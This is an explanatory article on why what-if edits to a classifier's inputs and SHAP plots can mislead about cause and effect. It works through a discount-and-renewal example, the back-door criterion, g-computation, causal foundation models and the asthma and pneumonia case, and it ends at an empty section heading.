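# What-if simulations and SHAP values as evidence about cause and effect

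## What is the difference between changing a model's input and changing the world?

A classifier is a program that estimates the probability of an outcome from the recorded facts about a case. A bank may use one to estimate whether a borrower will repay, and a telephone company may use one to estimate whether a customer will cancel. The facts are called features and written X. The outcome, Y, is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. To fit the classifier, an analyst uses past cases with known outcomes to find a function f such that f(x) is close to the share of cases with features x in which Y was 1. The features can predict the outcome without causing it. For example, a falling barometer predicts storms well, but holding its needle still does not prevent them.

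A fitted model f accepts any input, even one that describes no actual case. An analyst can therefore do a what-if run by copying a customer's record, changing one entry and computing the prediction again. The run takes little computation, needs no new data and gives a prediction for that customer, so analysts may be tempted to use it to decide what to do. People also use SHAP, a method that divides one prediction among the features, for this purpose.

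Kim, Park and Cho (2026), in *CARRE*, describe a system that chooses retention offers for telephone customers in this way. It uses a classifier trained on an IBM sample dataset of 7,043 customers and represents each offer as an edit to a customer's record. The price offer lowers the monthly charge by 8%, and the two-year offer changes only the contract entry. The system scores an offer by the fall in the predicted probability of cancelling, minus a penalty for cost. One customer, four months into a month-to-month contract, had a predicted probability of 0.741. Changing the contract entry to two years lowered it by 0.326, and the system recommended the two-year contract. This doesn't show that she would be more likely to stay if a sales agent persuaded her to sign, since people who sign for two years may be people who already meant to stay. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their risk reductions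 are changes in a model's predictions, and that they had no observed outcomes of real offers to check them against.

### Three quantities

The sentence "a discount changes the probability of renewal by ten points" could report any of three things.

- The change in the model's output, f(x′) − f(x), where x′ is the edited record. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, call this the model intervention effect: switch a feature from 0 to 1, keep every other feature as it was, and subtract.
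- The association, E[Y | X = x′] − E[Y | X = x]. The expression E[Y | X = x] stands for the average outcome among cases that happen to have X = x. Since Y is 0 or 1, that average is a probability.
- The causal effect, E[Y | do(X = x′)] − E[Y | do(X = x)]. Here do(X = x) stands for an intervention: someone sets X to x from outside, whatever value it would otherwise have taken.

If X is the model's only input and f fits well, the output change equals the association, up to error. With several features, the output change from varying one of them approximates the difference in outcomes between people who differ in that feature and match on all the others. This comparison is finer, but it is still between different people, and nobody intervened to set their values.

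Estimating the causal effect is harder. Hardt and Recht's textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) uses young drivers as an example. A large enough sample of records will show whether 16-year-olds have more accidents than 18-year-olds, but it may not show the effect of an action, such as whether raising the driving age by two years would reduce deaths. The 18-year-olds may be safer only because they have been driving for longer, in which case a law that makes everyone start at 18 would do little to reduce deaths.

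A what-if run is an intervention on the program. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) distinguishes an object's true features from the values entered into the algorithm. The two are ordinarily the same, but in a what-if run the analyst sets the entered value and leaves the true one alone. For example, an analyst can enter a 1 in the discount field without giving anyone a discount. Because the inputs cause the output, the result is a causal fact about the program. It holds whatever the causal relations among the features are outside the computer, so it does not reveal those relations.

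### A discount that seems to drive customers away

In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues simulated a subscription business in which a discount slightly raised the chance of renewal. The sales staff gave larger discounts to customers who seemed to have little need for the product, and need was missing from the data. The fitted model linked larger discounts to fewer renewals, the opposite of their causal effect.

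A smaller version of their case needs only arithmetic. Half of customers have a need for the product, which the company does not record. Discounts go to 20% of the customers with the need and to 80% of those without it. A customer renews with probability 0.3, plus 0.4 if the need is present, plus 0.1 if there is a discount. Among 1,000 customers, the expected numbers are:

| Need | Discount | Customers | Renewal probability | Renewals |
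|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 100 | 0.8 | 80 |
| yes | no | 400 | 0.7 | 280 |
| no | yes | 400 | 0.4 | 160 |
| no | no | 100 | 0.3 | 30 |

Suppose the model's only input is the discount. Its best prediction for each customer is then the renewal rate of that customer's discount group. Of the 500 customers with a discount, 80 + 160 = 240 renew, so f(1) = 0.48. Of the 500 without one, 280 + 30 = 310 renew, so f(0) = 0.62. A what-if run that adds a discount to a customer's record therefore changes the predicted renewal probability by 0.48 − 0.62 = −0.14.

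The run worked correctly. The association is also −0.14, and more data of the same kind would only confirm it. These predictions are the right ones for forecasting next year's revenue if the sales staff behave as before. But the discount helps both kinds of customer in the table, raising the figure from 0.7 to 0.8 for those with the need and from 0.3 to 0.4 for those without it. Pooling the groups reverses the comparison (Simpson's paradox) because four in five discounted customers lack the need, compared with one in five of the rest.

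### Causal graphs and the do-operator

Working out the effect of an intervention takes a description of how the data arise. A structural causal model is one such description. It has an equation for each variable, which computes the variable's value from its direct causes and a noise term. Hardt and Recht compare it to a computer program that generates a population line by line. For the discount example, let U₁, U₂ and U₃ be independent random numbers between 0 and 1:

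1. Need := 1 if U₁ < 0.5, otherwise 0
2. Discount := 1 if U₂ < 0.8 − 0.6 × Need, otherwise 0
3. Renewal := 1 if U₃ < 0.3 + 0.4 × Need + 0.1 × Discount, otherwise 0

This model's causal graph shows only which variables directly affect which others: Need → Discount, Need → Renewal and Discount → Renewal.

Observing a discount means running the program as it stands and keeping the customers for whom line 2 came out as 1. The intervention do(Discount = 1) means replacing line 2 with "Discount := 1" and running the program for everyone. In the graph, this deletes the arrow from Need to Discount. The share of customers with the need is 100/500 = 0.2 among those observed with a discount and 400/500 = 0.8 among those observed without. Under either intervention it stays at 0.5, because setting the discount does nothing to anyone's need. Hence:

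- E[Renewal | Discount = 1] = 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.48
- E[Renewal | Discount = 0] = 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.62
- E[Renewal | do(Discount = 1)] = 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.60
- E[Renewal | do(Discount = 0)] = 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.50

The causal effect is 0.60 − 0.50 = +0.10. The part of the association that comes from need is 0.4 × (0.2 − 0.8) = −0.24, so the whole association is 0.10 − 0.24 = −0.14. Abolishing discounts would lower renewals from the present 55% to 50%, though a manager who took the what-if run as advice might expect them to rise to 62%.

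The equations are assumptions that the company's records can't confirm. Suppose a second business has no hidden need, gives out discounts by coin toss, and finds that a discount lowers the renewal probability from 0.62 to 0.48. Its records of discounts and renewals would look exactly like the first business's, so the fitted model f and the what-if run would also be the same, but here the causal effect is −0.14. We therefore can't distinguish the two businesses by computing with f.

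### Confounders, mediators and colliders

Need is a confounder in the example, meaning a common cause of a feature and the outcome that makes them move together even where neither affects the other. Cheng and colleagues illustrate this with ice cream sales and drownings, which both rise in hot weather because more people buy ice cream and swim. Raising the sales figure in the data raises the predicted number of drownings, but selling more ice cream would not cause more people to drown. Hardt and Recht cite hormone replacement therapy, whose apparent benefit against cardiovascular disease disappeared once researchers identified socioeconomic status as a confounder.

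A mediator is a variable through which a feature affects the outcome. In 1973 the University of California, Berkeley admitted about 44% of the men who applied for graduate study and 35% of the women, yet four of the six largest departments admitted women at a higher rate than men. In one plausible causal graph, department is a mediator, because gender influences which department people apply to and the department influences their chance of admission. Under that graph, comparing men and women within a department removes the part of gender's influence that passes through the choice of department. The comparison is therefore suitable for studying how each department treats its applicants, but not for measuring the whole influence of gender on admission.

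A what-if run holds every other feature fixed, including mediators. In the telephone case, changing the contract to two years leaves the monthly charge unchanged, even if a real two-year contract would come with a different price. *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support* (2026) describes a causal what-if analysis, which would instead carry the change along the arrows of the graph, feeding each newly predicted variable into the next model until the change reaches the outcome.

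A collider is a variable with two causes on a path, and holding it fixed makes those causes statistically dependent. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a blood glucose test. In their equation, diabetes adds 40 to the reading and each unit of carbohydrate adds 0.4, so a breakfast of 100 units raises it as much as diabetes does. Breakfast and diabetes are independent in the population, but among patients with the same high reading, those who ate a lot are less likely to be diabetic because the meal accounts for the result. A model with both glucose and breakfast as inputs will correctly use this dependence to predict diabetes. A what-if run that adds carbohydrate to a patient's record will therefore lower the predicted risk of diabetes, even though eating a bigger breakfast doesn't protect against the disease.

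### The average customer and a particular one

The effect of +0.10 is an average over all customers. *Personalized Decision Making* (Mueller and Pearl, 2022) defines the effect on one individual as the outcome with the treatment minus the outcome without it, and nobody ever observes both. In its example, 10% of patients die in each arm of a drug trial. The drug may do nothing to anyone, or it may save 10% of patients and kill another 10%. The average effect is zero either way, but a patient deciding whether to take the drug would want to know which is true.

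In the discount example, the ten points are the share of customers whom a discount would win over minus the share whom it would drive away. Even a perfect experiment, with renewal rates of 60% with the discount and 50% without it, shows only that the share won over is between 10% and 50%. Ordinary records lower the upper limit to 43%, because a customer whom the discount wins over must either have had it and renewed (240 in 1,000) or have gone without it and left (190 in 1,000). Sometimes combining an experiment with such records narrows the range much more. In a numerical example from Mueller and Pearl, a trial shows the same 28-point benefit for men and women. Adding data on people who chose for themselves whether to take the drug shows that it saves 28% of women and harms none, while it saves 49% of men and kills 21%.

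The hardest question is whether a particular customer who had a discount and renewed would have renewed without it. We can answer it with a structural causal model in three steps, which Hardt and Recht list as abduction, action and prediction. In abduction, we restrict the noise terms to values compatible with what happened. Of the 240 customers like her, 80 have the need and a U₃ below 0.8, and 160 lack it and have a U₃ below 0.4. In action, we set the discount to 0. In prediction, we run line 3 again with the same noise, and 70 of the 80 and 120 of the 160 still renew. The probability that she would have renewed without the discount is therefore 190 out of 240, or 79%.

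That figure depends on a detail that no data can determine. Suppose line 3 used one random number for the case with a discount and an independent one for the case without. Every record and every experimental result would be as probable as before, but now only 70% of the 80 and 30% of the 160 would have renewed anyway, which makes 104 out of 240, or 43%. Watson and Beckers (2026) show in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* that such quantities remain underdetermined even with complete observational and interventional data.

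This is a problem for what-if runs, because they attach a figure to a named person, but the −0.14 on one customer's record is a comparison between two groups of other customers. *From What Ifs to Insights* (Shmueli, Martens and colleagues, 2025) points out that causal inference relies on group averages because individual effects cannot be measured, while counterfactual explanations of a model's decision address individual cases using predicted outcomes.

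For decisions about the future, the average effect is often enough. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) argues this using a toy model of a drug whose average effect is 0.5. Later information about one patient may change the conclusion about what would have happened to them without the drug, but the doctor was still right to give it based on what was known at the time. A company deciding whether to offer discounts next month is in much the same position and needs the average effect, +0.10.

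## When does a what-if run on a fitted model estimate a causal effect?

The company deciding on next month's discounts needs the average effect, +0.10, but the what-if run on its discount-only model gave −0.14. That model had no information about customers' need for the product. Suppose the company had recorded it. A well-fitted model would then be f(need, discount) = 0.3 + 0.4 × need + 0.1 × discount. The company could run this model twice on all 1,000 customers, changing everyone's discount and leaving everyone's need as it is:

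- With every discount set to 1, the average prediction is (500 × 0.8 + 500 × 0.4) / 1,000 = 0.60.
- With every discount set to 0, it is (500 × 0.7 + 500 × 0.3) / 1,000 = 0.50.

The difference, +0.10, is the causal effect. So what-if runs can estimate causal effects, but whether they do depends largely on which features the model includes and how those features affect one another in the world.

### Partial dependence and back-door adjustment

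If a feature has many values, an analyst can repeat this calculation at each of them and plot the averages. The statistician Jerome Friedman proposed this curve, the partial dependence plot, in 2001 as a way to visualise complicated models. For a feature X, with the model's other features written C, its height at x is

PD(x) = (1/n) × Σ f(x, cᵢ),

where the sum runs over the n cases and cᵢ stands for the other features of case i. An analyst can also draw f(x, cᵢ) as a separate curve for each case. These are individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves, and the partial dependence plot is their average.

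Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, point out that Friedman's formula is the same as one that Judea Pearl published in 1993 for estimating the effect of an intervention from observational data. Pearl's formula, the back-door adjustment, is

E[Y | do(X = x)] = Σ P(C = c) × E[Y | X = x, C = c],

where the sum runs over the values c. A well-fitted model's output f(x, c) approximates E[Y | X = x, C = c], and averaging over the cases weights each c by its share of the population, so the two calculations coincide. But Pearl's formula holds only for some choices of C, whereas a partial dependence plot takes every other feature that the model happens to have.

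Pearl's condition on C is the back-door criterion, which has two parts:

1. X does not affect any variable in C, directly or through other variables.
2. C blocks every back-door path between X and Y.

A path is any sequence of connected arrows, regardless of direction, and a back-door path is one that begins with an arrow into X. C blocks a path if it includes a non-collider on the path, or if the path contains a collider and C includes neither that collider nor anything it affects. In the discount example, the only back-door path is Discount ← Need → Renewal, and including need in C blocks it.

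To derive Pearl's formula, we group the population by the value of C and write E[Y | do(X = x)] as the sum over c of P(c | do(X = x)) × E[Y | do(X = x), c]. The first part of the criterion ensures that setting X leaves C unchanged, so P(c | do(X = x)) = P(c). The second part ensures that, among cases with the same c, X and Y are associated only through X's effect on Y. The cases observed at x therefore have the same average Y as the whole group would have if we set X to x, so E[Y | do(X = x), c] = E[Y | X = x, c]. Substituting both equalities into the sum gives the formula.

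The ordinary association weights the same group averages by P(c | X = x) instead of P(c). That is why the discount-only model gave 0.48 for a customer with a discount, while the adjustment gives 0.60.

Adding features does not always help. In one of Zhao and Hastie's graphs, a variable B is a common cause of X and Y, so C has to include it. But B is also a collider on a second path, X ← A → B ← D → Y, and including B alone opens that path. Including A or D as well closes it. The same graph has a variable that both X and Y affect, so a model that used every available feature would violate the criterion.

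What-if runs also fail when the feature is an effect of the outcome. Zhao and Hastie give the example of a teacher who uses students' grades to estimate how long they studied. The model may predict well, and adding a few points to a student's grade will raise the predicted hours, but it will not change how long the student studied.

### G-computation

Epidemiologists call the averaging procedure g-computation, or standardisation. Mourao, Hajage and colleagues (2026), in *Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference*, describe three steps:

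1. Fit a model that predicts the outcome from the treatment and the confounders.
2. For each person, predict the outcome with the treatment set to 1 and again with it set to 0, leaving the confounders as observed.
3. Subtract the second prediction from the first, and average over everyone.

Researchers who estimate causal effects with machine learning call this the S-learner, because it uses a single model. Step 2 is a pair of what-if runs. Unlike in ordinary what-if analysis, the analyst names one treatment before step 1 and chooses the other features because they confound its effect. Features that a company chose to make its classifier accurate may be a suitable set C for one feature but not for another. Anyone who reads a chart with one partial dependence curve per feature as showing causal effects is therefore making a separate assumption for each curve.

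### What the estimate assumes

A what-if run estimates a causal effect only if "discount = 1" describes a definite action. If the records put a free month and a half-price year under the same heading, the model learns the average result of the past mixture, and a new campaign may use a different mixture. One customer's discount must also not affect whether another customer renews. *Causal Foundation Models* (Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell, 2026) lists both requirements under the name "stable unit treatment value assumption". Many features in business data don't describe an action at all. For example, a company could reduce support calls by fixing its product or by hiding its telephone number, and a what-if run that lowers the number of calls gives the same result for both.

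There must also be no unmeasured confounding, meaning that among people with the same recorded features, those who received the treatment must be comparable with those who did not. The discount-only model violates this condition. Adding need to the model fixes the problem only if there are no other confounders, which we can't determine from the records. Stith and colleagues call the inability to test this condition the main drawback of back-door adjustment.

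Overlap means that people of every kind had some chance of receiving each value of the treatment. If the sales staff had given a discount to every customer who lacked the need, no record would show how those customers behave at full price. The model would still return a number for them, but it would be an extrapolation. When Mourao and colleagues built simulations from two medical datasets, they had to exclude patients whose combination of characteristics occurred with only one of the two treatments.

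Finally, the model has to be accurate on the edited records, and a good score on ordinary test cases does not guarantee this. Learning algorithms allow some bias to make their predictions less variable. An algorithm that gives little weight to the treatment can still predict well, but its estimate of the effect will be too close to zero. In one simulation by Mourao and colleagues, with samples of 200 patients, the treatment lowered the risk of pancreatitis by 6.2 points. G-computation with TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on millions of synthetic tables, misestimated this effect by an average of 4.3 points, compared with 0.5 for plain logistic regression. Fitting separate models for treated and untreated patients, a variant called the T-learner, reduced TabPFN's error only to 3.2 points.

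TabPFN did much better in *Does Predictive Performance Translate to Causal Performance?* (Weckstein, Dahabreh and colleagues, 2026). In the paper's harder simulation, the analyst saw only nonlinear transformations of the confounders. With 1,200 cases, conventional regression missed the effect by 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the truth only 5% of the time. TabPFN missed by 6%, and its intervals contained the truth 93% of the time. Several differences between the studies could explain the contrast. Weckstein and colleagues used a newer version of TabPFN, larger samples and continuous outcomes. Their main estimators were also doubly robust, meaning they combine the outcome model with a model of who receives the treatment and can tolerate errors in one of the two.

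In that simulation, the intervals from the conventional methods tended to contain the true value less often as the samples grew, because the intervals narrowed faster than the bias fell. An analyst might not notice this problem, because the regression appeared to balance the treated and untreated groups on the recorded variables even though it left them unbalanced on the true confounders.

### Direct and total effects

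The first part of the back-door criterion excludes mediators from C, and a simple example shows why. Let S be a pupil's weekly hours of tutoring, M the hours of homework and Y the gain in test score, and suppose that

- M := S + noise
- Y := S + 2M

An extra hour of tutoring adds 1 point directly. It also leads to an extra hour of homework, which adds 2 points, so the total effect is 3. A model with both tutoring hours (S) and homework hours (M) as features will learn f(S, M) = S + 2M, unless M equals S in every record, in which case 3S would fit the data equally well. A what-if run on S + 2M that adds an hour of tutoring holds homework fixed and gives 1, the direct effect. A model without M learns f(S) = 3S, and the same run gives 3, the total effect. A school deciding whether to pay for tutoring therefore needs the model with fewer features, even though it predicts less accurately. For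 linear models, *A Unified Graphical Criterion for Characterizing the Causal Interpretation of Partial Regression* (2025) confirms that a coefficient equals the total effect when the other variables satisfy the back-door criterion.

Holding a mediator fixed can also give a wrong direct effect. *An introduction to Causal Modelling* (2025) warns that conditioning on an intermediate outcome may open new non-causal paths. Suppose the noise in M is the pupil's unrecorded motivation U, which also raises the score, so that Y := S + 2M + 2U. Since U = M − S, the best prediction from S and M is S + 2M + 2(M − S) = 4M − S. A what-if run that adds an hour of tutoring with M held fixed now gives −1, although the direct effect is still +1 and the total effect +3. The sign is negative because M is a collider between tutoring and motivation, so of two pupils who do the same homework, the one with less tutoring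 is more motivated.

Loftus, Bynum and Hansen prove a general version of the first result in *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023). They show that a partial dependence plot gives a feature's natural direct effect on the prediction, which is the effect of changing that feature while each case's other features keep their original values. This agrees with Zhao and Hastie's result, because if X doesn't affect the other features, none of its effect passes through them and its direct effect equals its total effect.

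In their example, parental income P raises school funding F, and both influence a graduate's starting salary:

- F := 2P³ + noise
- Salary := F − P² + noise

Raising P from 0 to 1 lowers the salary by 1 if funding stays fixed, but raises it by 1 if funding can respond. Loftus and colleagues display the total effect by adding a causal model of the features, which calculates how a change in one feature changes the others before the record goes to the fitted predictor. An analyst who is unsure of the causal graph can plot the range of curves from several candidate graphs.

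These plots still describe the fitted model, which may be wrong about the world. For example, a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) fitted to the salary data showed a direct dependence on parental income that increased where the true dependence decreased.

If a mediator is missing from the data, a what-if run can't hold it fixed, so the effect that passes through it stays in the result. Zhao and Hastie describe a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who had asthma. Hospitals admitted these patients directly to intensive care, and the better care lowered their risk. The lower risk was real under that policy, but a hospital that used the model to send asthmatic patients home would remove the care that produced it.

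### House prices in Boston

Zhao and Hastie apply these ideas to data on 506 areas around Boston. They first ask how air pollution, measured by the concentration of nitrogen oxides, affects the median house price. The other features include crime, the number of rooms, the age of the houses and the distance to the city. They assume that pollution causes none of these features and that together the features block every back-door path. They describe such assumptions as their own subjective judgement. Under these assumptions, the partial dependence plot estimates the total effect.

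Zhao and Hastie fitted three kinds of model. The plots suggest that pollution makes little difference to prices until it reaches about 0.67 parts per 10 million, and that prices then drop. The individual curves from the random forest all drop at about the same place. Zhao and Hastie leave open whether the drop is causal or comes from confounding that the features do not capture. The agreement between the curves can't settle this, because a missing confounder could produce the same drop in all of them.

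Distance to the city's five main employment centres is a different case, because it may affect several other features, such as crime. In the raw data, houses further out cost more. Zhao and Hastie take this as the total effect of distance, because the other variables are unlikely to determine location. The individual curves hold the other features fixed and slope the opposite way. Among otherwise similar areas, those closer to work have higher prices, although the difference is substantial only very near the centres. Reading the curves as total effects would therefore give the wrong direction. Even the estimate of the direct effect would be distorted if an unrecorded factor affected both crime and house prices, as motivation did in the tutoring example.

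### Experiments and individual curves

Randomising a treatment removes every arrow into it, leaving no back-door paths to block. If the company had assigned discounts by coin toss, the discount-only model would have given f(1) = 0.60 and f(0) = 0.50, and its what-if run would have been right without any record of need. Randomisation also guarantees overlap. Statisticians still use g-computation in trials to adjust for characteristics that patients had before treatment, and *Assessing covariate-adjusted risk differences in small-sample clinical trials* (2026) reviews six ways of doing so. If a model fitted to trial data includes a variable that the treatment changed, its what-if run will still return a direct effect.

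Randomising a feature protects only that feature's estimated effect from confounding. One of the datasets that Mourao and colleagues used came from a randomised trial of the drug indomethacin, but they used it to study a surgical procedure that some of the patients had undergone. The procedure was not randomised, so they had to adjust for confounders as in any observational study.

Even with an ideal experiment, one person's curve doesn't give that person's counterfactual. When the model includes need, the curve for every customer who has the need runs from 0.7 without a discount to 0.8 with one, which are the renewal rates for the whole group. For a customer with the need who had a discount and renewed, the curve gives a 0.7 chance of renewal without the discount. But in the structural causal model, 70 of the 80 customers like her would have renewed anyway, a chance of 0.875. The two figures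 differ because the curve doesn't take into account that she renewed.

At best, the difference between two points on the curve estimates what Stith and colleagues call the conditional average treatment effect, which is the average effect among people with those features. According to Zhao and Hastie, if the feature being varied affects any of the others, the curve does not even give the expected outcome for those people.

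### Finding direct causes without a graph

Knowing the causal graph is a lot to ask, and Cheng and colleagues look for conditions that require less. They average the model intervention effect over a dataset and ask only whether the result is zero. They prove that a feature with a non-zero average is a direct cause of the outcome, and that a feature with a zero average is not, under four conditions:

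- The outcome does not affect any of the features.
- There are no unobserved variables.
- The model reproduces the conditional probabilities in the data exactly.
- The data show exactly the independences that the causal graph implies, so that no effects happen to cancel out.

Once the model has all the direct causes, other features that precede the outcome add no information about it, so changing them will not change an accurate model's predictions. An analyst needs to know only that each feature comes before the outcome, not how the features affect one another. However, indirect causes count as having no effect. If tutoring helped only by increasing homework, its effect by this measure would be zero.

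The second condition rarely holds, so Cheng and colleagues also consider hidden direct causes. If one of the features is a parent or an effect of a hidden cause, that feature will have a non-zero average and can serve as a proxy for the hidden cause. The analyst may also get false positives. A statistical test can remove those that are independent of the outcome, but others remain. If no feature is a parent or an effect of a hidden direct cause, the results can no longer be interpreted causally.

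In simulations with random graphs, the agreement between true direct causes and features with non-zero averages was close to 100% when no causes were hidden. It stayed between 84% and 99% when every hidden cause had a stand-in. When six hidden causes had no stand-in, agreement fell to around 70% and varied widely from graph to graph.

They also simulated car insurance claims from a known graph and trained a logistic regression and a random forest, which both reached 98.6% accuracy. The six highest-ranked features in the regression all encoded direct causes of the claim cost. In the random forest, the fourth and fifth features encoded the severity of the accident, although in the graph accidents raise the cost only through other variables. The regression's ranking was therefore a better guide to direct causes, even though the two models were equally accurate. The theorem avoids this problem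 by assuming a perfect model, which no analyst has.

### Models trained to answer interventional queries

Since 2025, researchers have trained models for tables of data that answer causal queries directly. Do-PFN, from Robertson, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *Do-PFN*, is an early example. Its training repeats four steps across millions of simulated worlds:

1. Draw a random structural causal model.
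2. Generate a table of ordinary observations from it.
3. Intervene on the treatment in the same model and record the outcomes.
4. Train the network to predict those outcomes from the ordinary table, the treatment value and a case's features before treatment.

A user then supplies a real table and asks for the distribution of outcomes under do(X = x), without providing a graph or training the model further. Steps 3 and 4 distinguish this from a what-if run on an ordinary classifier. To test whether those steps matter, Robertson and colleagues trained a control network, Dont-PFN, on the same kind of simulated worlds to predict ordinary observations. Do-PFN predicted the results of interventions significantly better than the control, and better than TabPFN, across six types of causal graph.

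One of those graphs had a hidden confounder, so the exact effect couldn't be determined. Do-PFN gave a wide distribution of outcomes, and its stated uncertainty was well calibrated. This is more useful than the single confident figure from a what-if run, but the calibration holds for worlds like those in the simulator. The two discount businesses described earlier, one with a hidden need and one without, have identical records but effects of +0.10 and −0.14. A network that receives only the records must give the same answer for both. Training can influence which effect the network treats as more probable, but the network still can't distinguish the two businesses.

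CausalPFN, a model from the same year, avoids the difficulty because it was trained only on worlds without unmeasured confounding, so its users have to assume that their own data have none. Stith and colleagues compared these models with older methods on data from a job-training study, using simulated outcomes so that the true effects were known. They took control groups from two surveys, CPS and PSID, and ensured that there was no unmeasured confounding. The table gives the average error in the estimated effect as a percentage of the true effect.

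| Method | Error, CPS | Error, PSID | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CausalPFN | 17% | 24% | 18 seconds |
| Do-PFN | 88% | 89% | 115 seconds |
| S-learner | 97% | 71% | 15 minutes |
| T-learner | 28% | 4% | 30 minutes |

The S-learner averages what-if runs, and it did badly here even though the identification assumptions held and an automated search had tuned its model for predictive accuracy. Do-PFN's estimates had shrunk toward zero. The times are less informative than they seem, because the older methods' figures mostly reflect the 15 minutes of tuning that Stith and colleagues allowed for each component model.

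CausalPFN's uncertainty intervals may be too narrow. In the pancreatitis simulation with 200 patients, Mourao and colleagues found that its 95% intervals contained the true effect only 76% of the time, although Stith and colleagues note that it is unclear whether Mourao's team had calibrated the model first. Mediators also remain a problem. Stith and colleagues cite work on the errors such models make when a user includes a feature recorded after the treatment.

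Some newer models accept causal knowledge from the user. *A Causal Foundation Model for Structure and Outcome Prediction* (2026) introduces TabPFN-CFM, which predicts both the causal graph and the results of interventions. A user who already knows the graph can supply it to improve the estimates. On real data, TabPFN-CFM predicted ordinary observations about as well as its competitors and predicted the results of interventions better.

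## How do hidden causes and correlated features mislead a what-if run?

A misleading what-if run can go unnoticed with real records because nobody knows the true effects. In a simulation, the analyst writes the equations and can compare the fitted model with the true effects. Dillon and colleagues did this for every feature of their simulated subscription business and found that the fitted model was wrong about several features besides the discount, for different reasons.

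### A simulation with known effects

The simulation generates 10,000 customers whose subscriptions are due for renewal. Its causal graph has these arrows:

- Product need → discount, monthly usage, bugs reported, renewal
- Monthly usage → bugs faced, ad spend, renewal
- Bugs faced → bugs reported, renewal
- Sales calls → product need, interactions, renewal
- Last upgrade → ad spend, renewal
- Discount, interactions, economy → renewal

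"Last upgrade" is the time since the last product upgrade, and "economy" is the health of the customer's regional economy. The company does not record product need or the number of bugs a customer runs into, so the model has eight features.

Dillon and colleagues fitted the model with XGBoost, a program that adds up many small decision trees, each of which corrects some of the error left by the trees before it. Each tree could apply at most two tests to a customer, and the program stopped adding trees once 20 in a row had failed to improve predictions for customers held back for testing. They then drew SHAP plots, which show how far a feature's value raises or lowers each customer's prediction. The table compares the patterns in those plots with the effects in the simulation's equations.

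| Feature | What determines it | True effect on renewal | Pattern in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount | hidden need, chance | small, positive | negative |
| Bugs reported | hidden need, hidden bugs faced | none | positive |
| Ad spend | monthly usage, last upgrade, chance | none | positive |
| Sales calls | chance | positive | positive, too small |
| Economy | chance | positive | about right |

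The discount, ad spend and bugs reported had the largest influence on the model's predictions. Two of these features have no effect on renewal, and the model gets the sign of the third feature's effect wrong.

### Hidden common causes

A discount makes renewal slightly more likely, but need has a much larger effect. For a customer with a 50% chance of renewing, the simulation's equations imply that the largest possible discount, half the price, would raise that chance to 54%. A rise of one standard deviation in need would raise it to 78%, with everything else fixed. The sales staff give an average discount of about 31% to customers whose need is one standard deviation below the mean and 19% to those one standard deviation above it. A large discount is therefore a sign of low need, and the model uses it as such when predicting renewal.

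The number of bugs reported has the same problem. Filing a report doesn't affect renewal, and each bug a customer encounters lowers the chance of renewal by less than half a percentage point for a customer with a 50% chance. But customers who need the product use it more, encounter more bugs, report a larger share of them, and renew more often. A what-if run that adds bug reports to a record will therefore raise the predicted chance of renewal, even though adding bugs to the product would lower the actual chance.

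The problem can't be detected from the eight recorded features alone. Dillon and colleagues grouped the features by how much their information about renewal overlapped. The economy, whose effect the model got right, overlapped little with the others, as one would hope. But the discount and bugs reported also looked fairly independent of the other features, because the variable that distorts their estimated effects was not in the data. In the story that accompanies the simulation, business partners who know how the sales staff hand out discounts provide the explanation.

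Predictive accuracy is also a poor warning of a hidden cause. *Failure of Machine Learning to infer causal effects*, an example in the documentation of the scikit-learn software library, simulates the hourly wages of 10,000 people. A college degree adds 2.0 to the wage and each unit of ability adds 5.0, while ability also makes a degree more likely. A linear regression that includes ability recovers the true coefficients and explains 97.5% of the variation in wages in the test data. Without ability it still explains 96.8%, but the coefficient on the degree is too large. The simulation's equations imply that graduates average about 0.19 more units of ability than non-graduates, which adds roughly 1.0 to their wages, so the coefficient should rise from 2 to about 3.

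A what-if run on the second model would therefore overstate the value of a degree by about half, although that model is only 0.7 percentage points less accurate. The difference in accuracy is small because parents' wages account for most of the variation in this simulation and ability for very little. An analyst without data on ability could not fit both models to compare them, and a score of 0.968 would give little reason to suspect a problem.

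### Asthma and pneumonia

The hidden variable can also lie between the feature and the outcome. In the best-known case, a model predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients with asthma because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project that compared methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One method produced readable rules, including one that asthma lowers the risk.

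The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which reached an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. (The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived.) The researchers still chose logistic regression for use on patients. They knew several ways to correct how a network handled asthma, but they worried that they couldn't read the network to find other patterns of the same kind. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia had also received more aggressive care, a network might have rated them as safe to send home.

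Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features. They fitted an additive model, which gives each feature its own curve and adds the curves up, and included ten terms for pairs of features. Its AUC of 0.857 was the highest of the five methods they compared, and an analyst could still inspect every curve. Asthma again appeared to lower the risk. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain did too, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients had also received earlier or more aggressive care.

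Evaluating the model on a test set can't reveal this error, because the asthmatic patients in the test set also received intensive care. The hospital needed to know each patient's risk under do(outpatient care), but its records contained little data on what happens to asthmatic patients who are sent home.

Caruana and colleagues propose that experts repair the model by deleting the asthma curve or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. This makes the model safer to use, but the size of the new effect comes from the expert's judgement. Deleting the curve amounts to assuming that asthma has no effect, which is also wrong if, as Caruana and colleagues say, asthmatic patients are at much higher risk without hospital care.

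### Features that overlap with each other

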